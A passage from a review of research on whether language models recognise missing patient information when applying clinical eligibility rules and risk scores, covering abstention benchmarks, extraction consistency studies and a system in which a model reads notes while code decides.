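Seo and colleagues attribute the poor result for uterine cancer to the complexity of its rules. One regimen, pembrolizumab with lenvatinib, requires patients to meet up to 11 conditions at once, including a genetic feature of the tumour, a score for how well they cope with daily life, and earlier treatment.

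The number of conditions can't fully explain the models' errors on uterine regimens, because ovarian regimens have the same average and the models did far better on them. Uterine regimens average 4.5 conditions and none has fewer than 3, so only a few can have close to 11. Yet the models got five in six of the undeterminable uterine cases wrong.

Where the guideline states a condition also seems to affect whether models apply it. The guideline groups regimens by purpose of treatment, under subheadings such as palliative care or maintenance (keeping a cancer in check after earlier treatment). The same regimen can appear under several subheadings with different conditions, and the insurer pays only for the listed purpose. The largest group of gap-filling errors came from ignoring the subheading. Another group involved conditions stated in footnotes. For one class of immunotherapy drugs, only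 a footnote states that the hospital must be on a list of institutions with qualified specialists, and most models missed this requirement.

Overlooking a condition is a different error from assuming that a stroke didn't happen. A model that misses the footnote won't check which hospital is treating the patient, so it can't flag that fact as missing. ClinDet-Bench removed this problem by testing only scores that the model could explain. The Korean test didn't, so its gap-filling total probably combines assumed facts with overlooked conditions. The two errors need different remedies, because a stricter instruction about missing facts won't help a model that has overlooked the condition.

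The models did recognise all of the ineligible uterine patients, so they could apply the conditions that those patients violated, possibly because a stated value makes a model more likely to check the related condition. For example, "first line" in the patient's details may lead the model to check which line of treatment the guideline requires. If the line of treatment is omitted, nothing in the details points to that requirement.

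### Invented patients with one or two gaps

One advantage of invented patients over real ones is that the correct answer is certain, because the researchers know which fact they left out and whether the rule needs it. If a model accepts both the eligible topotecan patient and the patient whose line of treatment is missing, the missing information did not change its answer, though under the rule it should have.

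Such cases can't show how often a model would be wrong in a hospital, because that depends on how many real patients are undeterminable. In the Korean benchmark, a third of patients are undeterminable, and about a third of GPT-5.4's "eligible" answers were for these patients. Suppose a clinic has 100 eligible, 300 ineligible and 600 undeterminable patients. A model that accepted 95% of the eligible patients, half of the undeterminable ones and none of the ineligible ones would report 395 as eligible, and 300 of those (76%) would be unproven. The Rennes records suggest that such a mix is plausible, since the open-world system there could not prove that any patient was eligible.

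Real records also have more gaps. The Rennes cases lacked about 40 of 65 values each, while the undeterminable Korean patients lacked one or two. A nearly complete case may be the hardest kind because it doesn't look incomplete. A model might answer "unknown" more readily when dozens of facts are missing, but it might then also do so for patients whom a single recorded fact rules out, and the Korean cases can't test either possibility.

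Seo and colleagues expect their figures to overestimate performance in practice, because they gave the models a tidy list of facts instead of real, untidy notes. They also note that their rule is stricter than clinical reasoning. If a record mentions no earlier treatment, a doctor may conclude that there was none, but a claims reviewer counts the evidence as missing. Nobody has measured how human reviewers would do on the same 222 cases.

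Two of the three researchers work for ETOILE, a Korean company that develops AI for health care. Kim Taerim is its co-founder and chief executive, and Seo is an employee. The company could benefit from evidence that general-purpose models aren't good enough on their own. The researchers say that the benchmark isn't a commercial product, that nobody funded the work, and that none of them has financial links to the makers of the models. They released the cases, prompts and scoring code, so others can check the result.

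### Adding an option to abstain

Both benchmarks allowed the models to answer "unknown". Medical exam questions usually don't offer that option, and *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of adding it. Its benchmark, MedAbstain, presents each of about 2,000 multiple-choice questions from two medical question banks in four versions, with or without an option to abstain and with or without the question's most important clue. GPT-4.1-mini chose and removed the clue. The models tested ranged from small open ones to Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

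Machcha and colleagues mainly measured how many answers a model treats as plausible. They used 30% of the questions to find the probability cut-off that keeps the correct answer among the plausible ones about 90% of the time, then counted how many options passed it on the remaining questions. For most models, adding the option to abstain increased this number more than removing the key clue did. The researchers conclude that an explicit option to abstain makes models more cautious. Part of the increase may be mechanical, since there is one more option that can pass the cut-off. The number of plausible answers also measures the model's uncertainty, so it should have grown most when the clue was removed.

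A smaller check by human annotators is easier to interpret. They judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 of 49 questions with the clue removed. Qwen models, given the option to abstain, did so on 5 of those 38 and on 2 of the 11 that a clinician could still have answered. So the models rarely abstained without reason, but they failed to abstain on 87% of the questions where they should have. The prompt may have discouraged them from abstaining, because it told them that exactly one option was correct and asked them to "make your best effort" to select it.

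In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answer to 500 medical exam questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small open models, which varied considerably in how often they chose the new option. Some kept picking wrong answers with high confidence. This is weaker evidence about how models handle missing patient facts, because the questions still contained all the patient facts. A model that worked out the right answer therefore had no accurate option to choose.

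*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models say they can't answer when they reply in free text, without a list of options to choose from. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer, and the 20 models tested included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, all of them now old. Another model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and its judgments were correct in 88% of a hand-checked sample. On MediQ, a medical dataset in which patient information is missing, the models almost never abstained when they should have. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

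Seo and colleagues cite both AbstentionBench and MedAbstain as showing that an explicit option to abstain leads to safer abstention, but only MedAbstain tested one. AbstentionBench tested a general instruction describing when a model should not give a definite answer. The instruction increased abstention without making the models abstain much more often on questions they could answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that training models to reason made them abstain less. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell by an average of 24%, even on mathematics and science questions, which such training focuses on. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. This may be because the training rewards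 correct final answers and uses questions that nearly always have one.

### Prompts and worked examples

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to be careful. Watanabe and colleagues compared four prompts on ClinDet-Bench:

- The plain prompt asked only for a judgement.
- The step-by-step prompt added an instruction to think through the case first.
- The warning prompt also told the model to choose "Unable to determine" if unsure, and claimed that the user would be "imprisoned and fined" for any mistakes.
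- The worked-example prompt set out the procedure of finding the lowest and highest possible score and comparing both with the threshold, followed by three solved cases.

Adding up the answers of all eight models gives the following accuracy.

| Prompt | Complete | Incomplete but determinable | Undeterminable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98% | 88% | 47% |
| Step by step | 99% | 88% | 52% |
| Warning | 98% | 87% | 55% |
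| Worked examples | 96% | 93% | 94% |

Prompts that asked for step-by-step thinking or warned of someone's imprisonment helped a little on average, but some changes were larger. With the warning instead of the plain prompt, GPT-5.2 rose from 9% to 30% on undeterminable cases and fell from 90% to 83% on determinable ones.

Worked examples raised accuracy on undeterminable cases to at least 88% for every model and 96% for GPT-5.2. Accuracy on determinable cases also rose, which is further evidence that a model can improve on one type of case without getting worse on the other. However, the models answered "Unable to determine" slightly more often than before in complete cases.

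Watanabe and colleagues don't regard this as a real solution. They argue that the models still can't come up with the procedure by themselves, that such prompts are closely tied to particular scores, and that patients or trainees wouldn't know how to write one. The last point is right about someone typing a question into a chatbot, but it matters less for a hospital or insurer, which can write the prompt once and add it to every case. The prompt also seems less closely tied to particular scores than they suggest. Its three worked examples all came from CHA2DS2-VASc, which isn't among the 16 scores tested, yet it worked for scores on pneumonia, liver disease and newborn babies.

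The low scores under the other prompts may partly reflect a misunderstanding about how to treat unmentioned items. The worked-example prompt taught the models a method, but it was also the first prompt to state that an unmentioned item could be either present or absent. The experiment can't separate these two effects. Testing a prompt that stated only this convention, without the method or the examples, would show how much the misunderstanding contributed.

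The Korean test suggests that stating the convention isn't enough when the rule is a long document. Seo and colleagues defined "undeterminable" from the start. After studying the errors, they wrote a new prompt that explained the guideline's levels, from general conditions down to footnotes, and told the model to check each condition in turn. Accuracy did not change significantly for any of the six models. The team compared overall accuracy, so worse results on the other patients could have offset better results on undeterminable ones. They didn't try worked examples.

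### Self-checking, reformatting and web search

Asking a model to check its own answer didn't help either. In a separate session, Watanabe and colleagues showed each model a ClinDet-Bench case with the answer it had given and asked whether the answer was correct. If models could detect their own premature conclusions, the answers they judged correct would be more accurate than the rest.

For the undeterminable cases under the step-by-step prompt, the eight models together approved 81% of their correct answers and 84% of their wrong ones. Keeping only the approved answers would have lowered accuracy from 52% to 51%. A model that has assumed a missing value once will probably accept the same assumption when it reviews its answer. o3-pro approved 62 of its 64 answers, of which 23 were right. Llama 4 Maverick approved only 9 of its 44 answers and rejected most of the correct ones.

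When Seo and colleagues converted the guideline from PDF to structured text, all six models became less accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each lost more than 10 percentage points, while the smaller declines of the other four could have been due to chance. Seo and colleagues think that the PDF's layout carries part of the rule's logic and that the conversion lost it. This explanation fits the errors with subheadings, since a regimen's place on the page determines which conditions apply to it.

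Giving the models access to web search made no significant difference, and they used it in at most 3.2% of cases. This is not surprising, because the missing facts were about an invented patient and could not be found online.

### Tests of newer models

In October 2026, the ClinDet-Bench team tested this question again with newer models and a different design. *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) showed each model two patients at a time, both with missing facts, and asked which case contained enough information to decide. Exactly one case in each pair did, so a model that guessed would be wrong half the time.

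The new design corrects a flaw in ClinDet-Bench. The team had made that benchmark's cases by removing more and more facts from complete descriptions, so undeterminable cases tended to have fewer facts than determinable ones. A model could therefore have got some answers right from the number of facts alone. That number is a poor guide to whether a case is determinable, since an earlier stroke is enough by itself to settle a CHADS2 case.

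In the new test, the two patients in each pair started with the same number of missing facts. The team then added one relevant fact about one patient, choosing a fact that didn't change which case was determinable. The table gives the share of wrong choices.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning | With reasoning, after adding a fact to the undeterminable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
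| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.5% | 12.5% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.2% | 10.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.5% | 16.7% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37.5% | 20.0% | 29.2% |

Without reasoning, the models did little better than chance. With reasoning at the highest setting tested, GPT-5.5 made almost no mistakes. The other four still tended to pick whichever patient had more relevant facts. Adding one such fact about the patient whose eligibility could not be determined raised Claude Opus 4.5's error rate from 12.5% to 23.3%, while the effect on GPT-5.5 was small enough to be due to chance. Adding irrelevant sentences, such as one about a drug allergy, had the opposite effect and made the models more likely to judge that patient's information insufficient, though reasoning removed most of this effect.

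This tendency could explain why the Korean near misses were so difficult. A record showing that a patient meets four of five conditions contains a lot of relevant information, and a model that relies on the amount of information will treat the case as settled.

The benefit of reasoning appears to conflict with AbstentionBench, where reasoning training reduced abstention, and with MedAbstain, where Qwen3 models abstained slightly less often with their thinking mode on. The newer models may be better, but the tasks also differ. In the paired test, the model is told that one of the cases lacks essential information and only has to find it. With a single patient, the model must check for missing information without being prompted, and then report it. Reasoning may improve a model's ability to check a case without making it more likely to do so. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't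 tested single cases, so GPT-5.5's 1.7% is not an estimate of how often it would reach a premature conclusion about a real patient.

In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested newer models on single cases, but for diagnosis rather than eligibility. They presented each of 50 synthetic patients at four levels, with a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the information revealed. GPT 5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B were not told how much they had seen, and could name a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the case to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 situations, the three models did not all make the same choice.

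The models disagreed even when they had all the information. Qwen still answered "unknown" in 50% of those cases, Gemini in 6% and GPT in 2%. None of them is clearly wrong, because no written rule specifies how much evidence a diagnosis needs, and even a full set of symptoms can leave the diagnosis uncertain. But the differences show how much the number of unknowns can depend on the model. If a hospital replaced one model with another, its staff could have far more or far fewer cases to follow up, even with the same patients and instructions. The hospital would need to rerun its tests on determinable and undeterminable cases before switching.

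## Do models tell no from not documented in clinical notes?

Seo and colleagues listed each invented patient's facts, so the models only had to identify which fact was missing. In a hospital, the facts are scattered through pages of notes, and a model has to find them before it can apply a rule. It also has to distinguish a note that rules out a condition from one that doesn't mention it.

If the notes don't mention pancreatitis and the model records "no", nobody asks the metformin patient about it. The opposite error, recording "not documented" when the notes include "no history of pancreatitis", means someone has to ask a question the patient has already answered.

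### One task in three wordings

Murin (2026), *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, examined how stable the distinction between "no" and "not documented" is when only the wording of the task changes. The notes were discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital, from the American MIMIC-IV collection. For each summary, a model answered "yes", "no" or "not documented" to 17 questions, such as whether the patient had acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function), lived alone or had a referral to cardiac rehabilitation. "No" required an explicit denial in the note.

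Murin wrote three prompts. The first described the task in ordinary prose, the second told the model to find the relevant passage before answering, and the third was a questionnaire. All three stated that if a note doesn't mention something, that does not mean "no". Murin ran them on gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, and on the larger gpt-5.4. Both versions date from March 2026, and newer models have since replaced them. Murin turned reasoning off and set the models' randomness to zero, so differences in the answers between prompts should come from the wording, not chance.

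Most summaries don't mention most of the 17 items, so two prompts would often agree even if the model ignored the note. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of notes on which two prompts give the same answer, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each prompt produces each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two prompts each produce "not documented" for 90% of notes and "no" for the other 10%, they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of notes. If they actually agree on 94%, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.12 / 0.18, or 0.67, so the 94% figure makes agreement look much stronger than it is once chance is taken into account.

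Murin used 1,500 notes to calculate the agreement (kappa) between each model's answers under each pair of prompts, separately for each item. The median kappa was 0.69 for the small model and 0.68 for the large one, so the larger model was no more consistent overall. Changing the model affected the answers more than changing the prompt's wording. When both models received the same prompt, the median kappa between their answers was only 0.32, 0.39 or 0.43, depending on the prompt.

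### Merging "no" with "not documented"

On a larger set of 6,500 notes, Murin sorted the small model's disagreements by type.

| Conflicting answers | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| "No" and "not documented" | 68.6% |
| "Yes" and "not documented" | 29.4% |
| "Yes" and "no" | 1.9% |

The prompts hardly ever produced opposite answers. In more than two thirds of the disagreements, the model answered "no" under one prompt and "not documented" under another.

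Murin then relabelled every "no" and "not documented" as "not yes", without running the models again. Disagreements fell from 24,523 to 7,688. This drop is the same 68.6% as in the table, because merging two labels removes every disagreement between them. The change in kappa is more informative because kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which also rises when there are fewer labels.

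| Model | Median kappa, three answers | Median kappa, "no" and "not documented" merged |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.68 | 0.91 |

The larger model was thus more consistent than the small one at recognising when a note recorded something as present, but this advantage disappeared when it also had to distinguish between what was recorded as absent and what was not documented.

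Murin suggests merging "no" and "not documented" where the distinction is unstable, or asking about documentation in a separate field. Merging makes the answers more repeatable, but an eligibility program that receives only "yes" and "not yes" can no longer return "unknown" for an undocumented disease. If it treats "not yes" as "no", it applies the closed-world default.

### Kidney injury and other items

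The medians hide large differences between items. The table shows how much kappa changed when Murin replaced the small model with the large one.

| Item | Change with three answers | Change after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive impairment, such as dementia | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Discussion of the goals of care | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| Referral to cardiac rehabilitation | −0.30 | +0.17 |
| Palliative care consultation | −0.38 | +0.09 |
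| Acute kidney injury | −0.40 | +0.06 |
| Median item | −0.02 | +0.10 |

For acute kidney injury, the three prompts gave much less consistent answers with the large model than with the small one. Once "no" and "not documented" were merged, the large model's answers were slightly more consistent than the small model's. The extra disagreement was therefore about whether the note ruled out kidney injury or didn't mention it, not about whether the patient had it.

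The prompts may explain some of this, because they share the rule about silence but differ in the details. The prose prompt allows the model to use what a note "strongly implies", the evidence-first prompt limits it to the note's actual text, and the questionnaire states that normal findings alone don't justify a "no". For example, a note might report normal kidney tests throughout a patient's stay without saying that the patient had no kidney injury, though the results come close to ruling it out. The prose prompt could reasonably lead to "no" and the questionnaire to "not documented". A larger model that follows each prompt more closely would then give more conflicting answers.

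This can't be the whole explanation, because the prompts also differ on cognitive impairment, where agreement rose the most. For a patient with delirium (temporary confusion) but no dementia, the prose prompt requires "no", while the evidence-first prompt allows "no" or "not documented".

Merging did not help on every item. With the small model, it lowered kappa for some pairs of prompts on do-not-resuscitate orders, lack of social support and delayed discharge. On those items, the model had distinguished "no" from "not documented" fairly consistently across prompts, and merging the two answers discarded that agreement.

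Murin had also tuned the questionnaire before taking these measurements. The first version's answers often conflicted with those from the other two prompts, such as "no" for cognitive impairment where they produced "not documented". Murin had gpt-5.4 rewrite the questionnaire, which cut the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75 on a set of 150 notes. A hospital that wrote three prompts without this step would probably see less agreement.

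### Consistency and correctness

Murin's study measures how consistently different prompts produce the same answer. It doesn't measure whether the answers are correct, because nobody read the notes to establish the right ones, and two prompts can produce the same wrong answer. A low kappa does mean that at least one of the prompts is often wrong, or that the notes support more than one reading.

The closest thing to an outside check is a comparison with the hospital's billing codes. For acute kidney injury, the small model's "yes" answers agreed with the codes fairly well (kappa 0.77 to 0.78, depending on the prompt). But this comparison can't test whether the model tells "no" from "not documented", because a missing code doesn't show whether the doctor ruled out kidney injury or never mentioned it.

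### JEV and Qwen Flash

He and colleagues did have reference answers. They compared JEV 1.14.0, the model that chooses among fixed labels, with Qwen Flash (qwen3.8-flash), a language model restricted to the same labels. They tested both models on 2,048 pairs of a patient and a condition. Of these, 774 came from TrialGPT's mostly synthetic patients, 322 from questions about MIMIC-III hospital notes and 952 from questions about MIMIC-IV notes.

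The table covers only the INSUFFICIENT label. Recall is the share of truly insufficient cases that the model labelled INSUFFICIENT, and precision is the share of its INSUFFICIENT labels that were correct. Each model received all the questions about a record in one request, and Qwen ran with reasoning turned off.

| Source | Insufficient cases | JEV recall | Qwen recall | JEV precision | Qwen precision |
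|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrialGPT | 243 | 67.5% | 49.0% | 64.6% | 81.5% |
| MIMIC-III | 142 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |
| MIMIC-IV | 30 | 96.7% | 83.3% | 46.0% | 51.0% |

On MIMIC-III, Qwen recognised only 14 of the 142 cases with insufficient information. It labelled about three quarters of the 142 as NOT_MET, treating missing documentation as a no. JEV recognised 80, and its INSUFFICIENT labels were just as reliable as Qwen's, so it was better at telling "no" from "not documented".

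On TrialGPT, JEV mostly traded one kind of error for another. It gave a definite answer in 75 cases labelled INSUFFICIENT, compared with 122 for Qwen. But it answered INSUFFICIENT in 80 cases labelled MET or NOT_MET, compared with 25 for Qwen. In total, JEV made 155 of these errors and Qwen made 147.

Two of the notes described earlier illustrate these errors. Qwen missed an explicit denial in one, labelling chest pain MET even though the note listed it among the symptoms the patient had denied. In the other, the note didn't record whether the patient had had visual symptoms before admission, but Qwen assumed a denial and answered NOT_MET. JEV was right about both. He and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations after seeing the results, so the cases don't show how common such errors are.

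### Reasoning and batching

He and colleagues also compared Qwen with its reasoning mode on and off. On TrialGPT, reasoning produced 19 more correct answers overall but lost six correct INSUFFICIENT answers. On MIMIC-IV, it produced one more correct answer overall, but lost five correct INSUFFICIENT answers and gained none. Reasoning also made the median time to assess a record about four times as long on TrialGPT and three times as long on MIMIC-IV.

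These numbers are small, and the changes in the average score across labels could be due to chance on all three datasets. But the results are in the same direction as those of AbstentionBench, in which models trained to reason abstained less often. They also show that a model's overall accuracy can rise while it gets worse at recognising missing information.

The way a program groups its questions can affect the answers. On MIMIC-IV, Qwen recognised 12 of the 30 insufficient cases when it received one question at a time, and 25 when it received the same questions about a patient together, with the same notes and wording. He and colleagues ran each version only once, so part of the difference may be variation between runs.

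All 30 cases also come from a single question about whether the patient's lowest recorded ejection fraction (the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat) was 40% or less. The MIMIC-IV figures therefore don't show how well either model recognises other kinds of missing fact.

### How the reference answers were made

A model can lose marks in these tests for misreading a note, or for using a different rule from the reference answers about what to conclude when a note doesn't mention something. The three sets of questions use different rules for this.

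Doctors assigned the TrialGPT labels under the policy described earlier, which allows some inferences from what a note omits. Both models received this policy, but a model can still read a note correctly and draw a different inference from an omission than the doctors did.

In *MIMIC-III-Ext-Synthetic-Clinical-Trial-Questions*, Woo, Burkhart and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-70B to draft questions and answers about real MIMIC-III notes, including some questions that the notes could not answer. They told the model not to write unanswerable questions about serious or chronic diseases, because a note would mention such a disease if the patient had it. They then reviewed 1,000 questions by hand and edited about 15% of the unanswerable yes-or-no ones.

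Llama did not apply the rule consistently. When a note didn't mention a disease, it sometimes treated the patient as having no history of it and sometimes treated the question as unanswerable. Woo and colleagues corrected the errors they found but warn that some patterns remain in the data. If a few undocumented chronic diseases are still labelled INSUFFICIENT, Qwen's NOT_MET would be marked wrong even though it follows the rule. He and colleagues don't report how many such cases there are. The instruction they published for the two models doesn't include the rule, so a model could be marked wrong for answering INSUFFICIENT about an undocumented chronic disease without having been given the rule.

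The MIMIC-IV questions leave much less room for disagreement. In *MIMIC-IV-Ext-Apixaban-Trial-Criteria-Questions* (2025), the same team wrote 15 yes-or-no questions based on a trial of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, and answered them for 100 patients. Nine specify "No" as the answer if the information is missing from the note. For example, the answer about bipolar disorder is "No" unless the note describes a diagnosis or history of it. The other six ask whether the note describes a condition, so "No" is also a natural answer when it doesn't.

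JEV answered 91.0% of the MIMIC-IV questions correctly and 75.5% of the MIMIC-III questions, while Qwen answered 91.7% and 56.2%. The notes and topics differ, so the rule for what to conclude when a note doesn't mention something may not be the main reason for the gap. But the results fit Woo and colleagues' advice to ask whether the note mentions a history of a disease, not whether the patient has one. The model's answer then covers only what is in the note, and the people who run the system decide what a missing mention means for that disease. If the question is about the patient, the model's answer may include an assumption about this that nobody notices.

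### TrialGPT's results in 2024

Much of this work follows the approach of TrialGPT, which Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Matching Patients to Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 check patients against trials one criterion at a time, with "not enough information" as one of four possible labels. Three doctors labelled 1,015 patient-criterion pairs and agreed on a consensus label for each. GPT-4 matched the consensus in 87.3% of pairs, close to the individual doctors' 88.7% to 90.0%. GPT-4's 87.3% combines all four labels, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4 recognised missing information.

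GPT-4 had the most trouble with exclusion criteria. It tended to confuse "not excluded", "not enough information" and "not applicable", although it recognised every case in which a patient met an exclusion criterion. Jin and colleagues examined 26 predictions that the doctors had judged incorrect. In about 31%, GPT-4 answered "not enough information" when the doctors thought the answer could be inferred. Another 27% resulted from the unclear boundary between "not enough information" and "not applicable".

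Qwen's main error on MIMIC-III was giving definite answers where the reference label was INSUFFICIENT. GPT-4 appeared to make the opposite error, answering "not enough information" too often, but that judgment depends on how undocumented facts are treated. Under a strict open-world reading, which treats them as unknown, some of those answers might have been correct.

The newer models scored lower than GPT-4, with JEV matching 72.6% of the TrialGPT labels in its test and Qwen matching 74.9%. The comparison isn't exact, because the test used about three quarters of the pairs and Qwen Flash ran without reasoning. GPT-4 may also have scored higher because the doctors graded its explanation for each pair before giving their own label. A plausible explanation may have drawn them towards GPT-4's answer, especially when the record lacked the relevant information and either label was defensible.

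TrialGPT's labels also affect how it ranks trials. Its best ranking formula subtracts a point if the patient fails any inclusion criterion, but not if information about the criterion is missing. If the model treats missing information as a "no", a suitable trial can drop far down the list. For exclusion criteria, the formula subtracts a point only if the patient meets one, so "not enough information" counts the same as "not excluded". The ranking also uses two overall scores from GPT-4, which could reflect the missing information.

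### Studies with only two labels

Much research on trial matching has no separate label for missing information. *Cohort Discovery*, a survey of the field by Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues (2025), defines matching as a series of yes-or-no results. Under this definition, a patient who matches any exclusion criterion is ineligible, and a trial is irrelevant if the patient does not match every inclusion criterion. If the notes don't mention a criterion, it still has to be counted as a yes or a no. If it is counted as a no, a single undocumented inclusion criterion makes the trial irrelevant.

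*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Evidence Localization in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026) uses the labels "Met" and "Not Met" for 288 patients. Its best model, MedGemma-27b, reached an overall score (micro-F1) of 0.89 out of 1. No method of searching the notes changed the results for one criterion, ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes) in the past year. The paper attributes this to limited documentation and the very uneven split between the two labels. A trial team can't tell from a "Not Met" label whether the notes rule out ketoacidosis or just don't mention it.

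*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) includes TrialGPT in its comparison but combines TrialGPT's labels for individual criteria into one decision per trial, so the final score does not preserve the separate labels.

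## Does it help if the model reads and code decides?

Language models can find facts in free text, which ordinary programs do poorly, but they often fill in missing facts when they also apply the eligibility rule. One possible remedy is to have a model read the patient's notes and have code make the decision.

### From the note to a question

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, built such a system for six scores that emergency departments use. It works in four steps:

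1. A language model reads the note and labels each input of the score as present, explicitly absent or unknown. For anything it labels present or absent, it copies the shortest passage that supports the label and gives its confidence.
2. Code searches the note for each quotation. If the exact words aren't there, the input becomes unknown. Code also converts units and rejects implausible values.
3. Code works out which scores are still possible. If they all fall in one risk category, the case is determinable and the system reports that category.
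4. Otherwise, the system asks the clinician about one input that could change the category, then repeats step 3 with the answer.

The HEART score for chest pain assigns up to 2 points for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. The system prompts for a missing troponin result only if those points could move the patient into a higher risk category.

Asking one question at a time makes some of the later questions unnecessary. Suppose a patient is 2 points short of the next category and two one-point findings are unknown. The patient needs both to reach that category, so if the clinician replies that one is absent, the other can't change the result and the system stops asking.

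The same method works for eligibility rules. For the metformin patient with an eGFR of 55, the first question would be about diabetes and, if the patient has it, the next would be about pancreatitis.

### Calculation errors

Code helps even when no patient information is missing, because models make mistakes in calculation. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (2026) tested 11 models on 30 invented outpatients with SCORE2, a European formula for ten-year cardiovascular risk. The models extracted the risk factors almost perfectly, but the best model, GPT-4o, reached a weighted kappa of only 0.69 with the risk categories that three cardiologists had assigned. Ten of the 11 models underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it. When the researchers put each model's own extracted values into a program, kappa rose to between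 0.85 and 0.90 for every model, so the improvement came from the calculation.

A German heart centre found a larger gap on the routine reports of 255 real patients. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on three heart scores. Agreement with experts (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) averaged 0.78 when the models extracted the facts and code computed the scores. It was 0.32 for the models alone and 0.31 for the treating physicians. The combined system also used knowledge that experts had prepared for it, so code was not the only difference.

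Giving the model a calculator could fix much of this, so these studies don't show whether code should also decide when the facts are sufficient.

### Five policies for 1,200 patients

Vera Zúñiga's simulation tests that directly. Besides HEART, it covers CURB-65 for pneumonia, qSOFA for suspected sepsis, PERC and Wells for blood clots in the lungs, and Cockcroft-Gault, which estimates kidney function for drug doses. Each score has 200 invented patients. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote their notes, which contain traps such as denials, outdated readings and diseases implied only by a drug. Every input had a 30% chance of being missing, and by design, half of the patients' notes have too little information to determine the category.

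The study compared five policies:

- "Ask-all" asks about every unknown input.
- "Bounds" is the four-step system above.
- "Bounds + checks" also asks the clinician to confirm an extracted value if it matters to the decision and the model's confidence is below 90%.
- "Missing = normal" applies the closed-world default, as MedCalc-Bench does.
- "Agent" gives the note and the list of inputs to Claude Opus 5.5, which can ask the clinician, run the calculator or answer.

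Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, read the notes for the first four. A program played the clinician and answered from the hidden facts, but troponin results were not yet available in 10% of cases.

| Policy | Accuracy | Questions per patient | Questions that could not matter | Premature conclusions | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-all | 99.4% | 1.78 | 48.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Bounds | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
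| Bounds + checks | 99.7% | 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Missing = normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 0.0% | 40.0% | 8.5% |
| Agent | 99.6% | 0.99 | 9.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The bounds policy was as accurate as asking about everything and asked about half as many questions. The default policy, which treats missing findings as normal, reached a premature conclusion for 40% of patients. Roughly four in five of those conclusions were still right, because most of the missing findings were normal. But nearly all of the default policy's errors placed patients in too low a category, since a normal value never adds risk.

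The default does worse as more inputs are missing. Vera Zúñiga repeated the test with perfect extraction on new patients and weighted the results to match the share of undetermined cases that would occur naturally.

| Inputs missing | Undetermined cases | Accuracy, missing = normal | Accuracy, bounds | Questions, bounds | Questions, ask-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 96.4% | 99.9% | 0.33 | 0.64 |
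| 30% | 61% | 89.9% | 99.7% | 1.14 | 1.93 |
| 50% | 82% | 82.4% | 99.4% | 2.16 | 3.29 |

However, the simulation removed normal and abnormal findings equally often, so a finding's absence from the record was not evidence that it was normal. Where doctors record abnormal findings more reliably than normal ones, the default would under-triage fewer than 8.5% of patients.

### An unreliable clinician

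In a second version, the simulated clinician could not answer 10% of questions, answered 5% wrongly and gave a quarter of the numbers only as a range.

| Policy | Accuracy | Premature conclusions | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-all | 87.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Bounds | 87.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Bounds + checks | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Missing = normal | 88.0% | 38.7% | 8.4% |
| Agent | 83.5% | 2.7% | 0.5% |

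By accuracy alone, the default now looks slightly better than the rest, because accuracy counts an unknown as an error. If the clinician can't answer the one question that matters, the bounds policy returns unknown and is marked wrong. The default rarely asks questions, so this rarely happens to it, and many of its guesses are right.

When the policies gave a category, the bounds policy was right about 97% of the time and the default policy about 90%. For 1,000 patients, that works out roughly as follows.

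| | Right | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds | 870 | 25 | 105 |
| Missing = normal | 880 | 100 | 20 |

The default classifies 10 more patients correctly and about 75 more incorrectly. It is better only if a wrong category is barely more harmful than an unknown one.

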